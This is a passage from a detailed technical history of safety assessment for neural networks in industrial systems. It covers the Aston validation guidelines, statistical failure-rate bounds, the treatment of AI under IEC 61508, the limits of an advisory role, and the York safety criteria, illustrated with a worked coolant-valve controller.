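In the other project, which was at an early stage, Aston University was working with a manufacturer of the electronic systems that set an engine's ignition timing and fuel injection. These systems look up each setting in a table, using quantities such as speed, load and engine temperature. Each quantity is typically divided into 16 bands, so a table that used three of them would have 4,096 cells. Engineers fill in the tables by adjusting a running engine until it performs well, which is slow, so most cells stay empty. Existing systems filled the gaps with straight lines between the measured values, which produced abrupt changes in slope. The aim was to fit a neural network to the measurements instead.

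The assessors again thought the technical work good, especially its thorough study of error bars. The specification was weaker. An ideal setting has to balance power, fuel economy, emissions and how the car feels to drive, but the developers had not ranked these objectives or set any numerical targets. Much of the early data analysis existed only in notebooks, and the assessors struggled to trace design features back to requirements.

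They also criticised an assumption about noise. The developers had trained the network by minimising the sum of squared errors, which is the natural choice if measurement errors follow a bell curve with the same width everywhere. But they had not checked whether the errors did, or how much it mattered if they didn't. A wrong assumption here can matter a good deal. Suppose five measurements of the best ignition angle at one operating point are 20, 20, 20, 20 and 30 degrees, the last because of a faulty sensor. The value that minimises the squared error is their average, 22 degrees, so the bad reading moves the setting by two degrees. A method that allowed for occasional large errors would give a value close to 20.

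Nabney and colleagues concluded from these trials that it should be possible to validate a network about as effectively as conventional software if developers work methodically and test properly. They thought the weaknesses in documentation, specification and the testing of assumptions were temporary, because the technology was young and had no standards, and many of the developers were academics without commercial software experience. The lead engineers on both projects found the assessment useful.

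The two trials offer modest support for such a broad conclusion. The sleep monitor only advised clinicians, and the engine system was a feasibility study in which one of the organisations behind the guidelines was also a developer. Nobody compared the assessors' verdict with later failures in service in either case, so the trials show that assessors could apply the guidelines and find real defects, but not how many defects remained.

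### Fischer's revised guidelines

In the project's second year, Fischer (1997) wrote a master's thesis with the same title as Paven's. It turned several of the vaguer rules about data into specific tests.

For example, Fischer's version of the guidelines required developers to check their assumption about noise by examining the residuals, the differences between the network's outputs and the targets. They had to confirm that the residuals averaged zero and, if they had assumed a bell curve, test for one with a plot or a standard statistical test. If the residuals failed, the developers had to choose another noise model and start again. These checks would have exposed any wrong assumption about noise in the engine prototype.

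Fischer also dealt with problems that have more than one right answer. For example, a network might be trained to find a number from its square. For an input of 4, half the training examples have the target 2 and half have −2. A network that minimises the squared error will give their average, 0, which is always wrong. Similar errors can arise whenever a network is trained to infer a cause from an effect. Where they could arise, the revised guidelines required the developer to model the whole distribution of targets for each input, which in this example would have separate peaks at 2 and −2.

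Other changes specified how much data to use for training and testing. For a problem with two classes, the number of training examples had to be at least the number of weights divided by the largest acceptable error rate. The 31-weight network from the fusion example would need 620 examples for an error rate of 5% and 31,000 for 0.1%. Developers with fewer than 100 examples had too few for a separate test set, so they had to use cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. With 100 or more, they usually put at least a third of the examples in the test set.

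Developers had to justify their choice of training algorithm as well, and Fischer recommended McNemar's test for those who could run each candidate only once. It ignores the examples on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. If a is the number that only the first gets wrong, and b the number that only the second gets wrong, the test calculates

(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

With a = 25 and b = 10, the result is 5.6. If the two algorithms were equally good, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so the developer has reasonable grounds for preferring the second. The test doesn't show whether a different set of training data would have reversed the result. To check this, Fischer recommended splitting the data in half five times and training both algorithms on each half.

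### Calculating a failure rate

A safety case needs a probability of dangerous failure, which average accuracy does not provide. Paven's thesis gave a procedure for calculating the overall failure rate of a network that predicts a quantity, and Fischer proposed a safety case based on such a calculation.

Consider a network that predicts the temperature of an engine part, with a dangerous limit of 600 °C. The system raises an alarm if the error bar around the prediction reaches the limit. An undetected failure occurs when the whole error bar lies below the limit but the true temperature is above it. Its probability is

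P(failure) = ∫ P(t > 600 | x) p(x) dx

where the integral covers the inputs x for which the system raises no alarm. The density p(x) gives the probability of meeting each input in service, and P(t > 600 | x) comes from the bell curve that the network's prediction and error bar define. With many inputs the integral is too complicated to work out exactly, so Fischer proposed the Monte Carlo method, which evaluates the expression at a large number of random inputs and averages the results.

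Suppose that under heavy load the network predicts 580 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C. An error bar of two standard deviations reaches 596 °C, which is below the 600 °C limit, so there is no alarm. The limit is 2.5 standard deviations above the prediction, so the probability that the true temperature exceeds it is 0.0062. If the engine runs under heavy load 5% of the time and is otherwise far from the limit, the overall probability of failure is 0.00031, which is within the SIL 3 range for a function that acts on demand.

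If the true standard deviation were 16 °C because the error bars did not generalise, the limit would be only 1.25 standard deviations away. The overall probability would rise to 0.0053, which is 17 times higher and only good enough for SIL 2. The calculation would still give 0.00031, because it relies on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. With error bars of two standard deviations, the calculated probability for any single input can never exceed 2.3%, however bad the network is. Questar's developers had found this sort of fault in their error bars.

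Fischer was more optimistic, and claimed that the resulting failure rate took every source of hazard into account and was better founded than the estimates for traditional software. The mathematics is explicit, but the hazards Fischer listed were sparse data, poor training data and inputs outside the network's domain. These are reasons a network might give a wrong output, whereas a safety engineer uses "hazard" to mean something like an overheated engine. Fischer left the safety requirements of the surrounding system to experts on that system, and listed a trial of the calculation on an industrial example as future work.

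### How much a clean test record proves

An assessor who doubts a network's error bars can test the network and count its failures. Nabney and colleagues suggested that networks might suit safety cases because their assessment is statistical, and such testing is the simplest way to check that suggestion.

Paven described a way to put an error bar on a test score. If a network gets a fraction e of n test examples wrong, the standard deviation of that estimate is √(e(1 − e)/n). For 5% errors in 1,000 tests, it is 0.7 percentage points. The formula is no use to a safety engineer who hopes to see no failures, because when e = 0 it gives an uncertainty of zero, even after a single test.

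A different calculation covers this case. Let p be the unknown probability that the network fails on a random test. If the tests are independent, the probability that it passes all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record very unlikely, so the tester looks for the value at which the probability of a clean record falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and therefore

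p ≈ 3/n

We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure probability is no more than about 3/n, because a network with a higher failure probability would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test runs. Similarly, after T hours of continuous operation without failure, we can say with the same confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 3/T per hour. The table shows how much failure-free testing would support the least demanding target in each level.

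| Level | Failure-free tests, for a function that acts on demand | Failure-free operation, for one that runs continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 34,000 years |

If a network passed all 7,200 tests, the number in the Questar study, the bound would be 3/7,200, or 0.00042. That is below the 0.001 limit for SIL 3 but well above the 0.0001 limit for SIL 4. With two failures the bound would be 0.00087, still within SIL 3, and with three it would be just over the limit. On this calculation Nabney and colleagues were right. Many projects can obtain a few thousand examples, and the result is a probability that can be used directly in a safety case.

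Several conditions have to hold, and the sleep monitor shows how easily they fail. One is that the samples are independent, but successive seconds of a recording resemble one another, and a network that misreads one patient may misread that patient all night. If 7,200 samples came from ten patients, and the network either worked or failed for a patient's whole recording, the tester would have only ten independent tests. The bound would then be 26%, which is too high even for SIL 1.

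The tester also has to know what counts as a failure. Two experts do not mark a sleep recording identically, so when the network disagrees with one of them, it isn't clear which is wrong. A claim that the network errs in fewer than one in a thousand cases means little if the experts disagree more often than that.

The same test supports a much weaker claim for a system that runs continuously, such as an engine controller. If each of the 7,200 samples represented one second, together they would cover two hours, and a test without failures would show only that the network fails no more than about 1.5 times an hour. Testing alone could not justify even SIL 1 for an engine controller without decades of running time, or many engines running in parallel.

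Another difficulty is that the last stage of the lifecycle includes retraining. This changes the weights, so strictly speaking the result is a new network with no test record. A developer who had accumulated 30,000 successful tests would have to repeat them or argue that the new weights were at least as good as the old ones.

Paven considered a theoretical guarantee, from a branch of mathematics called probably approximately correct learning, that relies on the training examples instead of separate tests. The developer chooses a maximum error rate ε, and the theory gives a number of examples that depends on ε and the design of the network. If the network misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of that many random examples, its error rate on future examples from the same source is very likely to be below ε. Paven noted that the results applied only to problems with two classes, and that the required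 number of examples was usually very large because the theory allows for the worst possible case. Independent tests can normally establish the same figure with less effort.

None of these limits is specific to neural networks. The 3/n bound also applies to a hand-written program tested as a black box. Networks fit reasonably well into a probabilistic safety case, but using them does not make small probabilities easier to demonstrate.

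### The argument over process evidence

Kurd and Kelly, who considered these proposals a few years later, preferred product evidence, as Weaver and colleagues did. A record that a team trained its network ten times from different starting points is evidence that the team took care, but it does not show what the chosen network will do when a sensor fails.

Fenton and Neil (1998) had the same doubts about software standards in general. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, they wrote that an assessor ought to be able to determine objectively whether a developer has complied, and that existing standards did not allow this. The Aston guidelines are open to the same criticism, because they require "suitable" techniques against local minima and overfitting but leave the assessor to decide what is suitable. Nabney and colleagues admitted that some checks only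 confirmed that developers had followed accepted good practice. They considered this undesirable for systems that need the highest levels of integrity, even though some existing standards allowed it.

But they never held that process evidence is enough, and the Questar assessment is a good argument for including it. The 3/n bound holds only if the tests are independent and representative. Test scores can't establish that, so an assessor has to examine how the developers collected the data, which patients and recorders they used, and whether they tuned the network on the test set. Here process evidence supports the product evidence, and Kurd and Kelly themselves accepted that the two might be closely linked in any justification of a network.

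The deeper disagreement was about what kind of product evidence to seek. The Aston guidelines included tests, error bars and monitors, but these did not provide the analysis that Kurd and Kelly wanted. Paven had deliberately left hazard and operability studies out of the first year's work, on the grounds that they belonged to system design and the preparation of the safety case. That division of labour is reasonable for an assessor, but it means the designer of the engine system can find out only by trial which combinations of speed, load and temperature might make the network output a damaging ignition angle.

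## The Health and Safety Executive's review of 2001 and the limits set by IEC 61508

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had to deal with whatever British industry installed, whereas Lloyd's Register assessed the products its clients brought to it. Bowell, Cleland and Emmet explained in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* that HSE needs to keep up with changes in computer-based control to give industry good advice. Around 2000, HSE paid for two reviews of less conventional software. Fox and Robertson (2000) covered expert systems, which apply rules written down from a specialist's knowledge, and Paulo Lisboa (2001) covered neural networks in *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks*.

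### Networks in British industry around 2001

Kurd and Kelly later cited Lisboa's report as an extensive review of neural networks in many safety-related areas. They named medicine, industrial process control and defence as typical areas, and added that networks there had only advisory roles because nobody had argued convincingly that they were safe. An advisory network might recommend shutting down a pump, for example, but a person would make the final decision.

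Tech Monitor had earlier reported two British applications of roughly this kind. A small firm called Neural Solutions developed an alarm monitoring system for intensive care units, meant to reduce the frequent false alarms about the severity of a patient's condition. The other application monitored the health of machinery at Blyth Power Station, north of Newcastle. According to the same report, about 1,000 British firms were investigating uses of networks.

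Some companies were also interested in using neural networks for control. Lennox et al. (2001), in *Industrial application of neural networks*, summarised a two-year investigation into process monitoring and control by the University of Newcastle, the computer services company EDS and 24 international companies based in Britain. RSSB's study, *The use of neural networks in the rail industry*, ended in 2003 and covered the strengths, weaknesses and possible applications of networks. Development practice lagged behind this interest. Nabney and colleagues had called for more standardisation and for more developers to adopt good practice.

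An engineer can read an expert system's rules and check them without running the program, which is not possible with the weights of a multi-layer perceptron. For example, a rule might tell the system to warn the operator if the pressure is rising and the relief valve is closed. A specialist can check whether this rule is correct and whether another rule contradicts it.

But readable rules did not make expert systems easy to approve. A contractor had earlier spent two years developing one for HSE, sponsored by about 30 companies, to help engineers design dust explosion vents. HSE's specialists and lawyers would not allow its release, when quality assurance standards for safety-related software were still immature. Years later, HSE's *Evaluation into the success of occupational health and safety regulators and organisations* found little information about the use of health and safety expert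 systems and no robust evidence from evaluations of them. Readable rules help an assessor analyse a system, but someone must still test whether it works.

### What the standard's entries on artificial intelligence cover

Kurd, Kelly and Austin later wrote that IEC 61508 allowed neural networks in safety-critical systems only at SIL 1, the lowest level. They also wrote that networks could serve as a "safety bag", an independent monitor that stops a system from entering an unsafe state. The standard's entries do not fully support either statement.

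Part 3 of IEC 61508 rates software techniques at each level, and Part 7 describes them. A December 1997 draft of Part 3 used four ratings (IEC, 1997). A developer may omit a "highly recommended" technique or use a "not recommended" one, but must explain why and agree the reason with the assessor. "Recommended" is weaker than "highly recommended", and a dash means no recommendation for or against.

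The table below gives the draft's ratings for three techniques. It also includes two ratings for the programming language C from the 2000 text of Part 7, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009) reproduces.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bag | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
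| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| C, whole language | Recommended | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| C, restricted subset with a coding standard and static analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

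Part 7 describes a safety bag as an external monitor that runs on a separate computer and follows a different specification. It continuously checks that the main computer's actions are safe, whether or not they are correct. If the main computer is heading for a hazardous state, either it or the safety bag has to bring the system back to a safe one.

The entry does not mention neural networks. Its only connection with artificial intelligence is its single reference, a conference paper called *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*, which may be why the York researchers associated it with networks. A network would make an awkward safety bag, because the monitor's own hardware and software have to qualify for the appropriate SIL, and networks are hard to justify at that level.

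The reverse arrangement, in which a conventional program monitors a network, fits the description much better. In the engine management example, the safety bag could reject any ignition angle that would damage the engine at the current speed and load. Engineers would need to know which angles cause damage and have a safe setting to use instead, but they would not have to predict when the network might output a damaging angle. A poor angle within the limits would still get through and waste fuel, since the safety bag is only meant to prevent damage.

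This kind of monitoring works less well for a network that classifies things. In the intensive care system, a second program would have to recognise when the network had dismissed a genuine alarm. A program that could do this reliably would make the network largely unnecessary. Designers can still add partial checks, such as always passing on an alarm when the heart rate falls below a fixed limit.

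The SIL 1 limit seems to come from the entry on artificial intelligence for fault correction, which covers systems that forecast faults from trends, correct them, and support maintenance and supervision while the plant is running. Part 7 lists as an advantage that the rules "might be derived directly from the specifications" and checked against them. This describes an expert system rather than a trained network, which has no such rules. One of the entry's two references is also a textbook on expert systems.

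A cross-reference in the entry also suggests why the rating was negative. It leads to a warning, in the section on error-correcting codes, that safety-related systems should normally discard faulty data because a code can correct only some errors properly. The concern seems to have been systems that repair a fault automatically and keep running. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system moves its functions onto whatever hardware still works, has the same ratings even though it need not involve artificial intelligence. On this reading, the entry would cover a network that replaced a failed sensor's reading with an estimate, but not one that predicted exhaust temperature from healthy sensors.

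The draft does not list neural networks as a technique in its tables of ratings, but that does not ban them. According to a note to the table of modelling techniques, readers should not assume that an unlisted technique is excluded, provided that it conforms to the standard. Even a rating of "not recommended" is open to argument, and restrictions on how a technique is used can change its rating. For example, the whole C language is not recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but a restricted subset with suitable checks is highly recommended at both.

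Kurd, Kelly and Austin were therefore wrong about the wording if they meant that the standard prohibits networks above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) went further, describing IEC 61508 as a standard that "practically" forbids artificial intelligence. Both readings describe practice better than they describe the standard's wording. A developer who sees "artificial intelligence" and "not recommended" in the same row may well choose another method rather than argue with an assessor about what the row covers. The railway industry had the same problem interpreting its own software standard. A draft amendment to *Railway Applications* proposed to clarify that its table, which has a row for artificial intelligence and machine learning, was mainly for the architecture of safety-related functions and did not strictly apply to support tools.

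### The requirements that networks could not easily meet

Other parts of the standard created more difficulty for networks than the row on fault correction. The draft of Part 3 required developers to verify the data a program uses, including whether the values are correct. Its example was a numerically controlled machine's parts program, which general-purpose software reads and carries out. The draft noted that people would regard such data as a program in other contexts.

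A network's weights are data of this kind, but no document gives their correct values, whereas an engineer can check a parts program against a drawing. If the drawing shows a hole 40 mm from the edge, the program should contain that distance.

The draft also required developers to check the code against its design without running it, using static methods such as inspection or proof. The forward-pass program would probably pass, because it is short and its formulas are exact. An assessor could therefore approve all the code and still know almost nothing about how the engine would behave.

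Developers could modify installed software only after an authorised request, and they had to analyse which parts the change affected and which hazards it might influence. For an ordinary program, this analysis may show that a change affects only one module, but retraining a network can change every weight at once, so the effects cannot be confined to one part in the same way. The draft recommended revalidating the complete system after a modification at SIL 2, and highly recommended it at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A network that kept learning in service would modify itself without any request, which is hard to reconcile with these rules.

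Some provisions of the draft were more favourable to networks, such as making testing the main method of validation. Part 7 also allowed developers to rely on a component's operating record if the component had an unchanged specification, at least a year of service, no safety-related failures, and operating experience from a known pattern of use. To show a failure rate below 10⁻² with 95% confidence, the component needed 300 runs, which agrees with the 3/n rule. For 10⁻⁵ with 99.9% confidence, it needed 690,000 runs, because replacing 0.05 with 0.001 in the earlier calculation changes 3/n to 6.9/n.

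A network whose weights never changed could accumulate such a record of operating experience. But Part 7 accepted that experience as the sole evidence only in rare cases, and without a precise specification it would be hard to show that the network's specification had stayed the same.

### Whether an advisory role makes a network safe

A developer who could not satisfy these requirements could instead leave the final decision to a human operator. The safety case could then rely on the operator's judgement and treat the network's advice as a convenience. This argument is sound if the operator would act safely even when the advice is wrong, which depends on how much the operator relies on it.

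Suppose a network warns of dangerous faults in a machine, and the operator acts on every warning. Let m be the probability that the network misses a fault, and r the proportion of cases in which the operator trusts its silence without checking. Let c be the probability that an operator who does check also misses the fault. The probability that both miss it is

P = m × [r + (1 − r) × c]

If c = 0.1 and an operator working without the network would also miss 10% of faults, the results for two networks are as follows.

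| How often the operator trusts the network's silence | Network misses 5% | Network misses 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 80% of the time | 4.1% | 12.3% |
| Always | 5% | 15% |

With the better network and an operator who always checks, the combined failure rate is within the SIL 2 range for a function that acts on demand. If the operator checks only one time in five, the rate is eight times higher and within the SIL 1 range, even though the network is the same and still only advisory. With the worse network, checking one time in five leads to more missed faults than if the operator had worked alone.

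These figures also assume that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the network's. They may be related, because a fault with faint symptoms is hard for both to detect. Voting among networks was disappointing for the same reason. If a checking operator misses half of the faults that the better network misses, the top figure in that network's column rises from 0.5% to 2.5%.

Experience may not make an operator more cautious. If a dangerous fault occurs once a year and the network misses 5% of them, the first miss will come after 20 years on average. Until then the operator will see only correct warnings and perhaps some false alarms. An operator who stops checking after five years without a miss is reacting reasonably, but has removed the safeguard the safety case depends on.

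In the intensive care system, a network with an apparently modest role can leave no room for human judgement. If the network silences an alarm completely, the nurse receives no advice to question, and r is 1 for that alarm. The system could still be useful, because staff who hear constant false alarms may respond slowly to genuine ones. Suppose a ward has 20 genuine alarms in a month and tired staff miss two of them. A network that silences one genuine alarm but helps staff respond to the other 19 would be an improvement. To show this, the developer would need to measure both the network's errors and the staff's behaviour, even if the network is called advisory.

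An operator can be a real safeguard under much the same conditions as a safety bag. The operator needs information that does not come from the network, such as readings from separate gauges, enough time to use it, and the authority to overrule the network's advice. Someone monitoring slow changes in a bearing at a power station might have all three, but nobody could review an engine's ignition settings many times a second.

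A network is safety-related by the ordinary definition if its wrong recommendation could lead an operator to cause harm or fail to prevent it, even if the operator takes the final action. The developer must then consider what happens if the advice is absent, late or wrong, as for any other function. For a machine monitor, wrongly reporting that a machine is healthy is usually more dangerous than giving a false warning, so the two errors need separate targets. The developer would also need evidence of how operators use the advice.

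The advisory restriction also ruled out tasks too fast for a person to supervise. Kurd and Kelly wanted to use networks in roles where a wrong output could lead directly to a hazard, and they set out to define what a safety argument for such a network would have to establish.

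## The York safety criteria, 2002 to 2007

Kurd and Kelly first set out their criteria in an internal York report in 2002 and published them a year later. The criteria were intended as a benchmark for networks in roles that require high dependability. *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) changed some of the wording and listed the faults each criterion was meant to address. The criteria specify how a network must behave but leave the developer to choose the kind of network and the evidence.

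### The top goal and the four criteria

The authors drew the criteria as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical setting. Three contexts qualify this goal. C1 requires the developer to specify the network model, such as a multi-layer perceptron. C2, as the authors explained it, limits networks to problems for which conventional software is unsuitable. C3 defines how to judge "acceptably safe". In 2003 the network had to satisfy the criteria, and by 2007 the judgement also depended on how the developer satisfied them, with a preference for product evidence from inside the network.

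The argument for G1 then rests on four criteria:

- **G2:** the network's input-output function is safely mapped, which means that the developer has removed or controlled any hazards it could cause.
- **G3:** the network's observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, even while it learns.
- **G4:** the network tolerates faults in its inputs.
- **G5:** the network does not create hazardous outputs.

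The 2003 diagram had four more contexts. Under C4, the network may perform only part of the target function, and under C5, inputs may be known or unknown. C6 defines a faulty input as one outside the specified set of inputs. C7 defines a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or the target function.

Kurd, Kelly and Austin listed these faults and failure modes, a failure mode being the way in which a failure shows itself:

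| Criterion | Faults | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | A weight has the wrong value; the network's structure prevents it from learning the function; a unit responds when it should not, or the reverse; a connection is missing or misplaced | A valid input produces a hazardous output; the output jumps during a series of inputs |
| G3 | Learning changes a safe output into a hazardous one; a new unit exceeds the memory; internal changes slow the response too much; the algorithm or structure cannot learn the examples | An input that used to give a safe output now gives a hazardous one; memory runs out; the response is late; training takes too long |
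| G4 | The input lies outside the valid region | The output is hazardous, missing or outside a safe region |
| G5 | Any fault, with the network viewed as a black box | The same as for G4 |

### A small controller

Suppose a reaction heats a chemical tank, and a network decides how far to open a coolant valve. Its input is the temperature T, between 20 and 100 °C, and its output u runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). It has two hidden units:

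u = v₁ g((T − 50)/4) + v₂ g((T − 70)/4)

Here g is the logistic function, and v₁ and v₂ are both 0.5. The network opens the valve to 0.50 at 60 °C and to 0.96 at 80 °C. In their hazard analysis, the engineers found that the reaction can run away unless the valve is at least 0.8 open at 80 °C and above, and that a sudden jump in the opening could burst a pipe. Opening the valve too far seems only to waste coolant.

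### G2 and the case for looking inside

An engineer can study the valve network in two ways. Pedagogical analysis uses only the network's inputs and outputs. In sensitivity analysis, for example, the engineer changes an input slightly and records how much the output changes. Decompositional analysis examines the individual units and weights. *Understanding the data*, a guide to extracting rules from networks, uses the term "translucency" for this difference between methods. Kurd and Kelly held that pedagogical analysis would not be enough for G2.

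One sophisticated pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It queries a trained network and builds a decision tree that approximates its answers. They reported that people could understand the trees and that the trees stayed close to the networks' behaviour. But a close approximation can still be wrong for the inputs that matter for safety. Suppose noisy data had given the valve network two extra hidden units, and these made the opening drop to 0.5 between 86 and 88 °C. A tree with one rule for everything above 80 °C could be right about 97.5% of the temperature range and still miss the hazard. Tests at every fifth degree would miss it too, and a much finer grid soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows.

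The weights of the original network give a much better argument. Because v₁ and v₂ are positive, the output can only rise with temperature, so its lowest value at or above 80 °C is the 0.96 it gives at 80 °C. One calculation covers every higher temperature, including those nobody tested. The logistic function is also never steeper than ¼, so the opening changes by at most

2 × 0.5 × ¼ × ¼ = 0.0625

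per degree, which rules out jumps. These two results, together with the hazard analysis that produced the limit of 0.8, are the kind of evidence the authors wanted for G2.

Decompositional analysis also lets engineers apply hazard analysis to individual parts of the network. For example, they can work out that if the unit centred on 70 °C fails to respond, the opening at 80 °C falls to 0.50. A test might reveal the same failure, but it would not show which part of the network caused it.

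This works because the example has two units with obvious roles. Kurd and Kelly pointed out that in a typical network, the function is spread across the weights. They suggested dividing networks into modules or finding designs in which each parameter has a meaning. This led them to hybrid networks, whose structure encodes readable rules, and to a safety lifecycle for developing them.

Analysis is still possible when the weights are scattered. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun extracted if-then rules from such networks using validity interval analysis, which works with ranges of values instead of single ones. In the valve network, for example, if T lies between 80 and 100 °C, one hidden unit lies between 0.9994 and 1 and the other between 0.924 and 0.9994, so the opening must lie between 0.96 and 1. This calculation doesn't require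 knowing what either unit represents. With negative weights, the calculated range can be much wider than the real one, because the calculation can combine extremes that the units reach at different temperatures.

Kurd and Kelly were right that testing alone cannot establish G2, but an engineer can sometimes prove a property of a network without being able to interpret the network. The engineer must already know which property to prove, though. The York researchers also wanted to discover hazards that nobody had listed, which is easier when the network's units have meanings an engineer can understand.

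### G3 and the price of constraint

G3 mainly concerns networks that keep learning. "Predictable" means the network responds as expected to the examples it has learned, and "repeatable" means a previously valid output does not become flawed as learning continues. The criterion applies to outputs, so the weights can change as long as the behaviour stays acceptable. The danger is that a network forgets old examples as it adapts to new ones.

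Suppose the coolant is colder in winter, and an opening of 0.30 is enough at 60 °C. The valve controller adjusts v₁ and v₂ by gradient descent, using only readings taken at 60 °C. It reaches the new target when the weights are about 0.285 and 0.482. But both weights also affect the output at higher temperatures, so the opening at 80 °C falls from 0.96, which was safe, to 0.73, which is hazardous.

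The evidence proposed for G3 was an argument that learning obeys behavioural constraints derived from hazard analysis. For the valve, the developer could fix the hidden units, forbid negative values of v₁ and v₂, and reject any change that takes the opening at 80 °C below 0.8. The output would still never fall as the temperature rises, so the opening would also stay at or above 0.8 at all higher temperatures. Learning adds no units, so memory use and response time cannot grow. The developer would still have to show that the network can learn its examples in the time available.

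| Version of the controller | Opening at 60 °C (winter target 0.30) | Opening at 80 °C (minimum 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning after installation | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Unrestricted learning | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Constrained learning, with weights of 0.28 and 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

Kurd and Kelly described this problem as a trade-off between performance and safety. Limits on a network make safety arguments possible but can remove the advantages that justified using one. They gave the example of allowing learning during development but forbidding it in service. Because the network no longer changes, the safety argument stays valid, but the valve would waste coolant all winter.

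Constrained learning avoids that waste in this example, but it restricts what the controller can do. If colder coolant meant that 0.6 was enough at 80 °C, the controller could not use that setting. It also could not learn a function that falls as the temperature rises. At the extreme, a controller that always left the valve fully open would meet the limit at every temperature, but it would not need a network.

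### G4 and G5

G4 deals with inputs that do not belong to the problem, in service or during training. Kurd and Kelly wanted the network either to detect and suppress them or to keep its outputs and weights in a safe state. One possible solution was a "gating network", which receives only data from a validated region. If a broken wire made the valve controller's thermometer read −40 °C, the network would close the valve almost completely. A gate could reject readings outside 20 to 100 °C, keep them out of the training data, and open the valve. The evidence for G4 would be an analysis and tests of the gate, and an argument that the network behaves safely throughout the range it accepts.

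G5 concerns only the output, which must not be hazardous whatever the condition of the input. For this criterion, the authors were willing to accept black-box arguments and suggested monitoring or limiting the output. As with the safety bag for ignition angles, a short conventional program could enforce the limit by raising any opening below 0.8 to 0.8 whenever the temperature is at least 80 °C.

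Such a limit applies to every output, including those for untested inputs. This is probably the best justification for accepting black-box evidence for G5 but not for G2, although the authors did not put it this way. On their own, tests support claims about the mapping only at the tested inputs. With suitable statistics, they can also support a claim about how often it fails overall. If tests were the only evidence offered for G5, they would be no stronger than the same tests offered for G2.

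Kurd and Kelly made G4 optional because it might depend on the application. By 2007 the explanation was that some developers could show their inputs would not be flawed. This is reasonable if the safety case contains that evidence, since the burden of proof has moved from the network to the sensors.

The definition of a faulty input causes more trouble than the option to leave G4 out. Suppose the thermometer sticks at 40 °C while the tank is at 85 °C. The reading is inside the specified range, so it is not a fault under C6, and the gate accepts it. The network then opens the valve to only 0.04, which would be correct if the tank were at 40 °C. The output monitor reads the same thermometer, so it does nothing. The controller has failed G5, but an output limit cannot prevent this failure without a separate thermometer. A developer who omits G4 must still provide evidence about the sensors to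 satisfy G5.

### Whether the list of faults is complete

Kurd, Kelly and Austin intended the criteria to cover all types of fault that lead to failure. A fault they miss is hard to find, partly because some entries are so broad. G5 covers any fault, and an engineer can describe almost any bad mapping as the result of a wrong weight.

Such broad entries are less useful for finding faults. After the unrestricted winter learning, v₁ is 0.285 and the valve no longer opens far enough, but the same v₁ would be safe if v₂ were 0.57. The fault is in the combination of the two values, and in a network with many weights there may be no sensible way to say which one is wrong.

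The list also barely addresses feedback between a controller and its inputs. If the tank responds slowly, the valve may open too far, close too far and keep swinging, even if the network's function is smooth and each output is acceptable on its own. The entry for jumps in the output does not cover this, because the tank's delay causes the swings. Engineers would need to analyse the controller and the tank together.

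A change outside the network can also make its limits wrong. If the coolant pump wears out, a valve that is 0.8 open may no longer cool the tank enough, even though the network is behaving exactly as before. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues (2009) acknowledged this kind of problem in their own approach in *Establishing a framework for dynamic risk management in 'intelligent' aero-engine control*. They wrote that fixed limits on behaviour may immediately become invalid under unexpected conditions, and that safety engineers could not practically determine such limits for controllers with several inputs. These are serious concessions because the arguments for G2, G3 and G5 all depend on knowing the limits.

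The 2007 paper allowed developers to add criteria if a particular kind of network introduced new faults. The list is more convincing as a checklist that engineers can extend than as proof that the criteria are complete.

### From "correctly mapped" to "safely mapped"

In 2003, G2 required the network's functions to be "correctly mapped", and Kurd and Kelly defined "correct" in terms of the target function. This definition is awkward alongside C2, because a developer who could write the target function down might not need a network.

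A developer has examples of the target function, and *Safe AI* (2022) treats such data as the specification of a learned component. But for inputs between the examples, the developer has nothing definite to compare the network with. C4 partly addressed this problem by letting the network perform only a subset of the target function, but the developer still needed to know what was correct within that subset.

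By 2007 the functions had to be "safely mapped". Kurd, Kelly and Austin explained that "safely" referred to mitigating or controlling the hazards associated with the mapping. The difference is easy to write down. If t(x) is the target for an input x, and S(x) is the set of outputs that would be safe, the two versions require

correct: f(x) = t(x)

safe: f(x) is in S(x)

For the valve, S contains openings from 0.8 to 1 at 80 °C and above, and any opening at lower temperatures. The separate limit on sudden jumps still applies. An engineer can state these limits without knowing the best opening at 60 °C. Under the new wording, a safety argument should therefore not depend on a complete specification, which a developer may never have.

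The authors still described G2 as assurance that the network represents the target function, which a developer needs in some form to judge whether the network is useful. But if G2's safety claim rests on S(x), the target function no longer has to be fully known.

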